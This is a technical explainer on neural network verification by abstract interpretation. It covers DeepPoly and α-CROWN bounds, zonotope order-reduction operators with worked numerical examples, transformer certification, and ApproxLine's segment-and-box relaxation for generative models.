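The triangle lies inside all the other shapes, but otherwise a shape with a smaller area need not lie inside a larger one. For example, only the parallelogram contains (−1, −2/3), and only the box contains (2, 0). Because the parallelogram dips below zero, a box can give a tighter lower bound than a zonotope straight after a ReLU. This is one way a cruder domain can end with a more precise answer.

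DeepPoly also bounds tanh with two lines. When the input range includes zero, both lines have the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends, so they are parallel. On [−1, 2], that slope is about 0.07 and the vertical distance between the lines is about 1.51. A box over the same range has height 1.73, so the lines are only slightly tighter.

### Carrying the enclosure to the next layer

A verifier also has to compute with the chosen shape in every later layer, and some shapes require much more computation than others. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, and interval arithmetic computes the next layer's bounds directly from them.

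The parallelogram needs a new generator. With l = −1 and u = 2, the transformer writes

y = (2/3)x + 1/3 + (1/3)β₂,

where β₂ ranges over [−1, 1] and covers the error of the straight-line approximation. If x = 0.5 + 1.5β₁, then y = 2/3 + β₁ + (1/3)β₂. The shared β₁ preserves most of the link between x and y. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, note that each unstable ReLU adds one generator in this way. The deepest network that they analyse has six layers of 50 ReLUs, so a zonotope analysis of it may add up to 300 generators to those that describe the input.

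For the two-line enclosure, DeepPoly stores two linear bounds and two numerical bounds for each neuron. It calculates the numerical bounds by back-substitution, which replaces each neuron in an expression with one of its linear bounds until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it replaces neurons that have positive coefficients with their upper linear bounds and neurons that have negative coefficients with their lower linear bounds.

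The DeepPoly paper works through an example with two inputs a and b between −1 and 1. The first layer computes s = a + b and d = a − b, which both range over [−2, 2]. ReLU turns them into r and t, and the next neuron computes v = r + t. Since r and t are each at most 2, interval arithmetic gives v ≤ 4. Back-substitution starts from the upper lines r ≤ s/2 + 1 and t ≤ d/2 + 1:

v ≤ s/2 + d/2 + 2 = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 + 2 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

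The improvement comes from b, which cancels. The true maximum is 2.

The same calculation can compare two outputs. In the example network, the first output lies in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which output is larger. But the outputs share a term that cancels when DeepPoly back-substitutes their difference. The difference is then at least 1, which proves that the first output is always larger.

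A triangle has two lower lines, and substituting both would multiply the number of expressions. If a neuron depends on k unstable neurons with positive weights, there are 2^k possible lower bounds, which is more than 10^15 when k = 50. Verifiers that keep the triangle therefore usually put its inequalities into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Verifiers that use star sets, which generalise zonotopes by adding linear constraints on the β's, do this. They may need two linear programs for each neuron, one for each end of its range.

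Singh and colleagues apply all four domains to a small network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs. The property requires the first output to exceed the second, and the true minimum difference is 0.2. Separate box bounds on the outputs give a lower bound of only −1, so the proof fails. The zonotope gives about 0.12 and DeepPoly gives 0.2, so both prove the property, as do star sets. DeepPoly is exact here because its lower line, y ≥ 0, matches the ReLU at the input where the difference is smallest.

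### Least area and the tightest output

Choosing the enclosure with the least area is convenient, but it does not guarantee the tightest output bound. In the earlier example, the two neurons have inputs x + 1 and x. If y is the output of the second neuron, one possible network output is y. Another is y − x/2, obtained by subtracting half of the first neuron's output from y and adding 1/2. Both have a true minimum of 0.

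| Enclosure of y | Area | Computed minimum of y | Computed minimum of y − x/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two lines, α = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Parallelogram | 2 | −2/3 | −1/6 |
| Two lines, α = 1/2 | 2.25 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Two lines, α = 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Box | 6 | 0 | −1 |

Of the two-line enclosures, the one with α = 1 has the least area, but it is not the best choice for either output. The best slope for y alone is 0, which gives twice the area, and the best slope for y − x/2 is 1/2, which is not an option under DeepPoly's rule.

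Area measures the fit over the whole range of x, while an output bound depends on the fit at the worst point, and the later weights determine where that is. If a later layer multiplies y by a negative number, the lower line does not affect the output's minimum. In a deep network, each neuron can reach the output along many paths, so the best slope is hard to read off from the weights.

### Optimising the slopes

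α-CROWN treats the slope of every unstable neuron as an adjustable number and searches for the slopes that give the best output bound. It first calculates an interval for each neuron's input, then chooses lines that are valid on these intervals, and finally substitutes backward to obtain a bound on the output. Because this bound depends on the slopes, the program can calculate its gradient and adjust all of them together. After each adjustment, it moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest end.

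For the output y − x/2, substituting αx for y gives the lower bound (α − 1/2)x. Its minimum over [−1, 2] is 1/2 − α when α is at least 1/2, and 2α − 1 when α is smaller. A search starting at α = 1 has an initial bound of −1/2. The gradient there is negative, so reducing α improves the bound. Reducing α by 1/2 raises the bound to 0, the true minimum of the output. Every slope α between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound.

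*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that in deep networks, a poor slope loosens the bounds at the next layer, and the loss compounds through later layers. For many activation functions other than ReLU, the upper line is adjustable too, which gives the search more freedom. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no search steps, while a search of T steps requires T full backward passes through the network.

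Slope optimisation cannot remove every loss. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of looseness. Functional loss arises when the lines fit the ReLUs poorly over the set on which they must be valid. Geometric loss arises when that set is larger than the true set of inputs to the layer. If the set is a box, the best α gives the exact minimum over the box of any weighted sum of ReLU outputs, so there is no functional loss, but the box may be much larger than the true set.

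Enclosing the inputs in a box adds especially much space when the permitted change to an image has a limited Euclidean length, because the inputs then form a ball. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an image with 784 pixels, the factor is 28. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, reduces the added space by intersecting the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one can again add a great deal of space.

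Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape but let the slopes vary more freely, because the slopes that suit a box may not suit a smaller set. In one of their examples, an upper line with the usual slope u/(u − l) cannot move closer to the ReLU even though the set has shrunk, while a line with a different slope can. On five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new method improved verified accuracy, the share of test images proved robust, by 17% to 57.5% over the best existing methods. When the verifier could also split hard cases into smaller ones, the improvement was 27% to 63.5%. This is strong evidence that tighter enclosures matter in practice, but the method changes both the set and the slopes, so the figures do not show how much slope optimisation contributes by itself.

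### Enclosing several neurons together

Even the triangle can be too loose, because it treats each ReLU separately. In the example with v = r + t, the upper lines allow v = 3, and neither a triangle nor a better lower slope changes this. But s and d cannot both be 2, since s = 2 requires a = b = 1, which makes d = 0. An enclosure of both ReLUs together can use this to add the constraint r + t ≤ 2, which gives the true maximum of v.

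*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses the term "convex relaxation barrier" for the limit on methods that enclose one neuron at a time. Enclosing groups of neurons jointly can overcome this barrier, but it adds substantially to the running time. A layer with 500 unstable neurons has 124,750 possible pairs and more than 20 million triples. Using more groups or larger ones makes the result more precise, but larger groups are harder to process. An exact convex enclosure of a whole layer typically needs exponentially many constraints.

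The 2026 paper therefore proposes a compromise: it selects a few neurons by a rule of thumb, calculates joint bounds for them and encloses the rest separately. Another option is to process the neurons one after another, using each result as the input to the next step. This can be more precise than enclosing them all independently, but the result may depend on the order, and the steps can no longer run in parallel. The choice between separate and joint enclosures also affects which functions a network can express if it must be precisely analysable, which matters when designing networks for verification.

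### Stopping back-substitution early

Back-substitution can also stop before it reaches the inputs, as in the DeepPoly variant that ProveSound verified. The verifier then inserts the numerical bounds of the neurons in the current expression, which replaces their linear relations with a box for that calculation. This is relaxation in the strict sense, because the tighter relations are available. The size of the enlargement depends on p, the number of layers that back-substitution goes back.

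In the example with v = r + t, p = 0 gives v ≤ 4. Going back through the ReLUs gives v ≤ s/2 + d/2 + 2, but since s and d can each be 2, the bound is still 4. Only the next step, which expresses s and d in terms of a and b, reduces it to 3. Extra steps therefore help when they reach a layer where terms cancel, and may not tighten the bound before then.

This can reduce computation substantially because back-substitution is the most computationally intensive part of DeepPoly. For one neuron, the computation grows with the square of the largest layer's width and in proportion to the number of layers. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *A Tensor-Based Compiler and a Runtime for Neuron-Level DNN Certifier Specifications*, measured the trade-off on 32 image classifiers by creating a family of verifiers, DeepPoly_p, and increasing p from 0 to the full length of each network.

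Running time rose with p, but precision did not always follow. In six representative networks, the effect depended on the training method:

- With standard training, precision generally continued to rise as p increased.
- With adversarial training, which uses deliberately difficult inputs, it rose over the first few layers and then levelled off.
- With certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds during training, it did not rise with p.

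This pattern is less useful as a rule across the full set of 32 networks. The depth at which precision stopped rising ranged from zero to the whole network, and the training method did not predict it, so a user would have to test several values of p on each network. Where precision levelled off early, stopping there made the analysis up to 139 times faster with no loss of precision.

In the same study, the fastest analysis (plain box analysis) had a mean precision of 23% across the 32 networks, compared with 74% for the most thorough (full DeepPoly). Their geometric mean running times were 0.13 and 7.58 seconds.

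Faster software can make early stopping less necessary. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which computes in advance the parts of the calculation that depend only on a network's architecture and can reuse them for different inputs and weights. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the bounds. Scepter completed full DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed in the same tests had about 968,000 neurons. Although the analysis can finish on large networks, its bounds there may still be too loose to prove useful properties.

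## How is a zonotope enlarged so that fewer numbers describe it?

The usual order reduction operators keep the most important generators and either enclose the rest in a box or lengthen the kept generators until they cover the rest. Verifiers need order reduction because ReLU layers keep adding generators and affine layers do not remove them.

The technique is older than neural network verification. Albarghouthi traces the zonotope domain to Girard, who introduced it in 2005 to check systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Control engineers also found that their zonotopes took more and more numbers to describe, and most of the operators below come from their work.

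### How generators accumulate

Each unstable ReLU adds a generator to the zonotope. In an example from *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025), only the second of two neurons is unstable, and the transformer turns the generators (1/2, 1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2) into the three generators (1/2, 1/4), (−1/2, 1/4) and (0, 1/4).

The new generator has a single non-zero entry, because the error affects one neuron. The next affine layer multiplies it by the weight matrix, which usually fills the whole column. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, write this as a matrix update. If H holds the error generators so far, a layer with weights W, slopes α and error sizes γ turns it into

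[diag(α) W H, diag(γ)],

where diag(·) is the matrix with the given numbers on its diagonal. H gains one column per neuron, and only the columns of stable neurons are zero.

After L layers of n neurons, a zonotope that began with h₀ generators can therefore have up to h₀ + Ln. For 784 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is up to 10,784 generators with 1,000 entries each, or about 43 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Convolutional networks need much more memory. If a layer has 100,000 activations and a tenth of them are unstable, that layer alone adds 10,000 generators with 100,000 entries each, which take 4 gigabytes.

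Time grows faster than memory, because an affine layer needs about n² multiplications per generator and the k-th layer receives about kn generators. L layers therefore need about L²n³/2 multiplications. Holding the number of generators at n lowers the total to Ln³, which is a fiftyfold reduction for 100 layers.

Some networks cannot be analysed with zonotopes unless the number of generators is reduced. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) verifies networks called monDEQs, which apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. These networks have no fixed depth, so the number of generators has no limit known in advance.

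### Boxing the surplus

Let a zonotope in n dimensions have centre c and generators g₁, …, g_h, and suppose the analysis can afford ρn generators. The operator that Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to Girard has three steps:

1. Keep (ρ − 1)n generators and call the others surplus.
2. For each coordinate i, add up the absolute values of the surplus generators' i-th entries. Call the sum rᵢ.
3. Replace the surplus with n new generators r₁e₁, …, r_n e_n, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

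Combastel's version boxes the generators with the smallest Euclidean length. Either way, boxing saves space only when there are more than n surplus generators.

The new zonotope contains the original one. In any point of the original, the surplus generators contribute t = Σ βⱼgⱼ, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1. So |tᵢ| is at most rᵢ, the sum of the absolute i-th entries of the surplus generators, and tᵢ = rᵢηᵢ for some ηᵢ between −1 and 1. This gives t = Σ ηᵢrᵢeᵢ. The contributions of the centre and the kept generators are unchanged, so the point also belongs to the new zonotope.

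Boxing never changes the range of a single coordinate, because rᵢ is exactly what the surplus generators contributed to it. But it can lose information about how the coordinates vary together. Boxing a surplus generator that lies along an axis loses nothing, while boxing the diagonal (1, 1) replaces it with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which turns a line segment into a square.

Repeated boxing can compound this loss, and control engineers call this the wrapping effect. Suppose the input set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], each layer rotates its input by 45 degrees, and the analysis boxes the result after every layer. Each step multiplies the half-width by √2, so after ten layers the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown.

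A rotated box often fits better. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_n such that the surplus generators extend as far as possible along the first, then along the second, and so on. The operator replaces the surplus generators gⱼ with the generators rᵢuᵢ, where rᵢ = Σⱼ |uᵢ · gⱼ|. The containment proof above still applies in the rotated coordinates. The ranges along u₁, …, u_n stay exact, but the ranges of the original coordinates can grow.

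### Absorbing the surplus into the kept generators

Krsmanović and colleagues credit Scott with a different operator, which adds no generators:

1. Choose n linearly independent generators b₁, …, b_n and make them the columns of a matrix B.
2. Write each surplus generator g as a combination of them, with coefficients v = B⁻¹g.
3. For each i, add up the absolute values of the i-th coefficients over all surplus generators. Call the sum rᵢ.
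4. Multiply bᵢ by 1 + rᵢ and delete the surplus.

The enlarged zonotope contains every point of the original. By the same argument as for boxing, the surplus part of such a point is Σ wᵢbᵢ with |wᵢ| ≤ rᵢ. The basis contributes Σ βᵢbᵢ with |βᵢ| ≤ 1, so the two parts add up to Σ (βᵢ + wᵢ)bᵢ. Each coefficient βᵢ + wᵢ has absolute value at most 1 + rᵢ, so it equals θᵢ(1 + rᵢ) for some θᵢ between −1 and 1. The lengthened generators (1 + rᵢ)bᵢ can therefore produce the same sum.

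For the same final number of generators, absorption leaves room for more of the original ones, because boxing uses n generators for the box. But absorption can work poorly when the basis generators are nearly parallel, such as b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (1, 0.1). The short surplus generator (0, 0.5) equals −5b₁ + 5b₂, so absorbing it makes both basis generators six times as long and widens the range of the first coordinate from [−2, 2] to [−12, 12]. Boxing (0, 0.5) would not enlarge the zonotope at all, because that generator lies along an axis.

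### The operators on one example

An example zonotope has centre 0 and six generators. We keep (3, 1) and (1, 2), and treat the four shortest as surplus: (0.5, −0.3), (0.2, 0.4), (−0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1).

Boxing adds up the absolute entries, which gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.1 for x and 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0 for y. The new generators are (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.0). The greatest value of x is 3 + 1 + 1.1 = 5.1 both before and after, and that of y stays at 4.0. The greatest value of x − y, however, rises from

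2 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 4.5

to 2 + 1 + 1.1 + 1.0 = 5.1.

Absorption first writes the surplus in terms of the kept pair.

| Surplus generator | Multiple of (3, 1) | Multiple of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.3) | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0.20 |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The kept generators (3, 1) and (1, 2) grow by factors of 1.44 and 1.62, to (4.32, 1.44) and (1.62, 3.24). The maximum of x rises to 5.94 and that of y to 4.68, but the maximum of x − y stays at 2.88 + 1.62 = 4.5. It stays the same because x − y is positive on (3, 1) and negative on (1, 2), and no row of the table has two coefficients of the same sign. The two parts of each surplus generator therefore change x − y in the same direction, so treating them as independent does not increase its maximum.

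The rotated frame here has directions (2, −1) and (1, 2), and gives the generators (0.88, −0.44) and (0.38, 0.76). The next table compares all the results and adds a milder absorption, which keeps the two longest surplus generators and absorbs only the other two.

| Operation | Generators | Max x | Max y | Max x − y | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.10 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 44.1 |
| Box the surplus | 4 | 5.10 | 4.00 | 5.10 | 53.6 |
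| Box it in the rotated frame | 4 | 5.26 | 4.20 | 4.70 | 48.5 |
| Absorb two, keep two | 4 | 5.38 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 45.2 |
| Absorb all four | 2 | 5.94 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 46.7 |
| Box everything | 2 | 5.10 | 4.00 | 9.10 | 81.6 |

Boxing gives tighter bounds in some directions and absorption in others, even with equal numbers of generators. Here, the analysis can prove x ≤ 5.2 only by boxing the surplus generators along the axes, and x − y ≤ 4.6 only by absorbing them. Absorption gives the smaller area in this example, but a verifier usually needs the ranges of the weighted sums that the next layer computes rather than the area. Krsmanović and colleagues use that layer's weights to choose between the two operators.

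### Error consolidation

Müller and colleagues use one formula that covers all these cases. Let A be the matrix of existing generators and à any invertible n × n matrix. The consolidation coefficients are

r = |Ã⁻¹A|1,

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry and 1 is a column of ones, so that r contains the row sums. The new generators are the columns of Ã, each multiplied by its coefficient. If à is the identity matrix, this boxes the whole zonotope. If à holds principal directions, the result is a rotated box. If à holds the kept pair from the example, the coefficients are 1.44 and 1.62, as before.

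The CH-Zonotope domain adds a separate box term, as a hybrid zonotope does. In each round of the analysis, the affine layer converts the box term into n ordinary generators, which it can transform exactly. Consolidation then reduces the total number of generators to n. The ReLU puts its new errors into the box term, so the number of generators does not rise until the next round. An element therefore never needs more than n² + 2n numbers between rounds, however many rounds the analysis runs.

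The verifier Craft was about a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers for monDEQs, handled networks about ten times larger and achieved 25% higher certified accuracy. These figures are dated, since they compare Craft with the tools of its time. They also reflect a new way of analysing the loop, so they do not measure the effect of consolidation alone.

Craft uses principal directions for Ã because Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, found them to be the tightest choice that was still practical in high dimensions. A later experiment shows that the resulting sets can be very loose. Kousik (2026), in *Zonotents*, followed randomly chosen linear systems for 20 steps and reduced the zonotope to n generators after each step. In ten dimensions, the final set from principal directions had 7 × 10¹⁹ times the volume of an ellipsoid that held 99.9% of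 the probability. A box aligned with the system's covariance had 10¹² times the ellipsoid's volume. These ratios correspond to about 97 and 16 times per dimension, so neither set would be tight enough to verify much. Reducing to n generators at every step is severe, so the experiment is evidence against frequent reduction as much as against the choice of directions.

### Decorrelation in hybrid zonotopes

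A hybrid zonotope already has a place for independent errors, so boxing its surplus takes no new generators. Mirman and colleagues define two decorrelation layers for this. DecorrelateAll is the simple form from the first section, which leaves only a box. DecorrelateMin_k keeps k shared errors. It ranks them by the sum of their absolute coefficients over all neurons and moves the others into the box term:

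new b_v = b_v + Σ |e_vj|, summed over the removed errors j.

In the worked example, the sums are 4, 3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. DecorrelateMin₂ therefore keeps (3, 1) and (1, 2) and puts (1.1, 1.0) into the box term. The result is the same set that boxing gave.

For a layer of 784 neurons and 100 kept errors, the hybrid form takes 79,968 numbers. An ordinary zonotope takes 693,840, because it has to store the box as 784 further generators. But the next affine layer would map those generators exactly, whereas the hybrid zonotope's box term stays a box. Decorrelation therefore loses precision twice, once when it moves errors into the box and again when later layers mix the coordinates.

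In a toy network with three neurons per layer, Mirman and colleagues create two shared errors after the first hidden layer and use DecorrelateMin₁ to remove the smaller error after the second layer. The final set is still more precise than the one from a box analysis.

### Losing the connection to the inputs

A zonotope describes a set of points, and its multipliers, the β's, link it to other quantities in the analysis. A reduction can break these links even when the set barely grows. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) gives an example from program analysis. A variable x lies between −1 and 1, and a program sets y to x + 1 when x is positive and to x − 1 when it is negative.

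One enclosure writes y as x plus a new error between −1 and 1. A different zonotope also encloses the pairs (x, y) and lies strictly inside the first, but it describes both variables with new multipliers, so neither is linked to a copy of x saved earlier. If the program later subtracts such a copy from y, the larger enclosure still gives the range [−1, 1]. With the smaller one, the analysis can only combine y's range [−2, 2] with the copy's range [−1, 1], which gives [−3, 3].

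Boxing leaves the kept generators and their multipliers unchanged, whereas absorption keeps the generators' directions but changes what the multipliers mean, because θᵢ mixes the old βᵢ with parts of the surplus. This matters for verifiers that compare sets from different layers. Koller and colleagues, for example, use the multipliers shared by the input and output sets to find which inputs could lead to an unsafe output. If a reduction absorbed surplus into the input's own generators, the verifier could no longer identify those inputs this way. Trapiello and colleagues note that a sound reduction need not preserve any old multipliers, but that preserving the important ones often limits later losses.

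### Products and polynomials

Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply activations by each other, which creates approximation errors even without an activation function. If x = 1 + ε₁ and y = 1 + ε₁, then xy = 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₁². A zonotope cannot contain squared terms, but ε₁² lies between 0 and 1, so 1/2 + ε₂/2 covers it. The product becomes 1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, with one new error symbol. An attention layer uses such products to compare each word with every word in the input, including itself. With four attention heads and 20 words, it calculates 1,600 scores, and the analysis may add a symbol for each.

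Noise-symbol reduction limits this growth by the same rule as DecorrelateMin, keeping the symbols with the largest total effect and boxing the rest. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used it in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, which introduced DeepT, a verifier whose zonotopes can also describe input changes of limited Euclidean length. On average, DeepT could certify predictions for changes 28 times as large as the best earlier method could, though this comparison with the methods of 2021 is now dated. It also certified long sentences in which every word could change to any synonym, where testing each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. According to Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, the dot products in attention layers are still one reason transformers are so hard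 to verify.

Another option is to allow the squares. A polynomial zonotope uses products and powers of the multipliers, so it can bend. Trapiello and colleagues enclose ReLU on [−1, 2] with the quadratic

0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125,

give or take 0.125. The straight-line enclosure of the previous section needed an error of 1/3 on the same interval. But squaring multiplies terms. In their example the input to the ReLU is 0.5 − 0.5s₁ + s₁s₂, which has two terms besides the constant, and the output has six.

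Their reduction encloses the terms with the shortest generators in intervals. The two smallest here are 0.0625s₁² and 0.125s₃. Their sum ranges from −0.125 to 0.1875, so 0.03125 + 0.15625s₄ covers it, and five terms remain. The enclosure loses the link between s₁² and the other terms that contain s₁.

Exponent relaxation, which Ladner and Althoff developed for neural network verification, instead replaces a power with a different one and adds an error to cover the difference, so that terms with the same exponents can merge. For example, s³ differs from 0.75s by at most 0.25 when s lies between −1 and 1. An expression that contains both s³ and s can therefore drop the cube, add 0.75 times its coefficient to that of s, and cover the difference with one independent error. This keeps most of the cubic term's dependence on s, which replacing s³ with an interval would discard.

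### Reduction that holds only with a stated probability

All the operators so far keep every point. Kousik drops this requirement to get much smaller sets. A zonotent is a zonotope with a probability density on it, typically a bell curve cut off at the edges, and a reduction may discard regions where the density is low. Kousik defines three versions. An outer reduction encloses the whole zonotope. An inner reduction stays inside it and may discard a share ζ of the probability. A free reduction may also discard a share ζ, but it can cover points outside the original.

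For the free reduction, Kousik rescales space so that the bell curve has the same width in every direction, and then takes a cube around the mean with half-width

Φ⁻¹(1/2 + (1 − ζ)^(1/n)/2),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With ζ = 0.001 this is about 3.5 standard deviations in two dimensions and 3.9 in ten.

In the experiment on linear systems, the free reduction satisfied its limit in every dimension tested. After 20 steps, its set had 1.1 times the volume of the 99.9% ellipsoid in two dimensions and 13.9 times in ten. For the better outer reduction, the ratios were 19 and 10¹². In simulations, at least 99.89% of the states lay inside the free reduction's set at every step. Inner reductions worked only in low dimensions. One of the two versions failed to satisfy its limit at every step in four dimensions, and the other ran out of time in six or more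 dimensions.

These small sets cannot be used in an ordinary robustness proof, because the induction in the second section fails for any input whose activations lie in a discarded region. An attacker can look for such inputs. *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff, 2025) points out that safety verification needs reductions that enclose the original set. The discarded shares also add up, so 20 inner reductions with ζ = 0.001 can change a computed probability by up to 0.02, even if every other step is exact. Probabilistic reduction suits questions about random disturbances with a known distribution. Kousik's experiments and guarantees concern such systems, with affine dynamics and no ReLU layers.

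### Checking that one zonotope contains another

Since a faulty reduction would make a verifier unsound, it would be useful to check each result by testing whether the new zonotope contains the old one. In general, this is very hard. For two zonotopes with the same centre, *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* gives an exact criterion. The zonotope with generators gⱼ lies inside the one with generators g'ⱼ if and only if

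Σ |u · gⱼ| ≤ Σ |u · g'ⱼ| for every direction u.

There can be too many directions to test. Testing those perpendicular to the outer zonotope's faces is enough, but m generators in n dimensions can produce up to 2·C(m, n − 1) faces, where C(m, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the m generators. The boxed zonotope in the worked example has eight sides, few enough to check by hand, but 200 generators in 100 dimensions can produce more than 10⁵⁹ faces.

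Checking containment is a form of network verification. Because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), a small ReLU network with input u can compute the left side of the criterion minus the right side, and containment fails exactly when the output is positive for some u. Earlier work had shown the problem to be coNP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. That left open whether the exponential part of the running time could depend on the dimension alone, which would make large zonotopes in a few dimensions easy to compare. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses the connection to network verification to rule this out under standard assumptions. Under those assumptions, the running time must include the number of generators raised to a power that grows in proportion to the dimension, so listing all the vertices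 is essentially the best general method.

A verifier therefore relies on a proof that its operator is sound, such as the two above, and does not test the sets afterwards. Craft is an exception, because it has to detect when a new set lies inside the previous one before it can stop iterating. Müller and colleagues use a quick test that can miss a true containment but never reports a false one. Let the outer set have centre a, an invertible generator matrix A and box term b, and let the inner set have a', A' and b'. The test is

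|A⁻¹A'|1 + |A⁻¹diag(d)|1 ≤ 1, with d = max(0, |a' − a| + b' − b).

The containment check merges the inner set's generators along the outer set's directions and tests that none of the merged generators is longer than the outer generator in the same direction. The vector d covers whatever the outer box term cannot. The runtime grows roughly with the cube of the dimension when the inner set has a moderate number of generators. An alternative based on linear programming is nearly exact in up to ten dimensions, but its runtime grows with the sixth power of the dimension, which makes it too slow beyond about 50 dimensions.

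In the worked example, the test returns exactly 1 in both rows when the outer set is the fully absorbed zonotope, which confirms the containment. When the outer set is the hybrid form with kept generators (3, 1) and (1, 2) and box term (1.1, 1.0), the test returns 1.44 and 1.62, so it fails, even though the proof for boxing guarantees that this set contains the original. This happens because the test uses spare room in the box term only to make up for a shift of the centre or for the inner set's own box term, not for the inner generators. In such a case Craft would keep iterating, which takes more time but does not affect soundness.

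## How is a union of line segments and boxes enlarged to save memory?

ApproxLine replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes and leaves the other segments exact. It needs this relaxation because a deep network can bend one line into more segments than a graphics card can store.

### Every image along a line

The generative models that ApproxLine analyses are decoders. A decoder is the part of an autoencoder that produces an image from a code, and the encoder is the part that computes the code of a given image. The space of all codes is called the latent space. Mirman and colleagues compute the codes e₁ and e₂ of a photograph of a face and its mirror image. The decoder turns the points on the segment between e₁ and e₂ into faces at intermediate angles. A third network, the attribute detector, identifies features such as baldness or a moustache. These features do not depend on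 the head's angle, so the detector's output should stay the same along the whole segment. The verifier treats the decoder and the detector as one long network whose input set is the segment.

The images do not lie on a straight line, although their codes do. A convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like a double exposure of two heads facing opposite ways. No face on the path looks like this. If the detector's output is different for this average, no convex enclosure of the images can prove the property, however tight it is. Even if the output is correct, the enclosure also contains every other mixture of images on the path, and a wrong output for any of them makes the proof fail.

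### Splitting a segment where a ReLU bends it

On a segment from q to r, coordinate i has the value qᵢ + t(rᵢ − qᵢ), where t runs from 0 to 1. It reaches zero at

t = −qᵢ/(rᵢ − qᵢ).

If this value lies between 0 and 1, the ReLU bends the segment there. Between two consecutive bends no coordinate changes sign, so the ReLU layer acts as an affine map and the piece stays straight. We can therefore cut the segment at these points and pass only the endpoints of the pieces through the layer. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) use this in their ExactLine algorithm to compute exactly what a network does along a line.

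They illustrate it with a small network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and computes a loan score and a premium:

ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3) and ReLU(2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3).

Suppose someone aged 20 who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady rises in between. The inputs to the two ReLUs then move from (−1, 4) to (2, −2). The first input reaches zero at t = 1/3 and the second at t = 2/3, so the ReLU outputs follow the chain of line segments through (0, 4), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0). These four points describe the network's output for all ten years.

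Deeper networks can need many more points. Each coordinate crosses zero at most once along a segment, so a layer of d ReLUs cuts the segment into at most d + 1 pieces. The next layer can cut every piece again, so l layers can produce up to (d + 1)^l pieces, or about a million for three layers of 100 ReLUs. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth even in narrow networks. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it L times gives a zigzag with 2^L pieces, although each layer has only two neurons.

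Sotoudeh and Thakur found that in practice most ReLUs do not change sign along the line, and their program often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Mirman and colleagues accept this for classifiers but expect decoders to be harder. A good decoder has to bend the line a lot to keep every point on it a plausible face, so they expect better decoders to produce more segments.

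Each piece also takes a lot of memory. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, which take about 49 kilobytes in 32-bit arithmetic. About 244,000 points of that size would fill the 12 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card that Mirman and colleagues used.

### The two relaxation operators

ApproxLine's two operators box single segments and merge boxes. The bounding box of the segment between points c and d is

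{x : min(cᵢ, dᵢ) ≤ xᵢ ≤ max(cᵢ, dᵢ) for every i}.

The smallest box around a segment's two endpoints contains the whole segment, because each coordinate of a point on the segment lies between its values at the endpoints. Merging boxes replaces them with the smallest box that contains them all.

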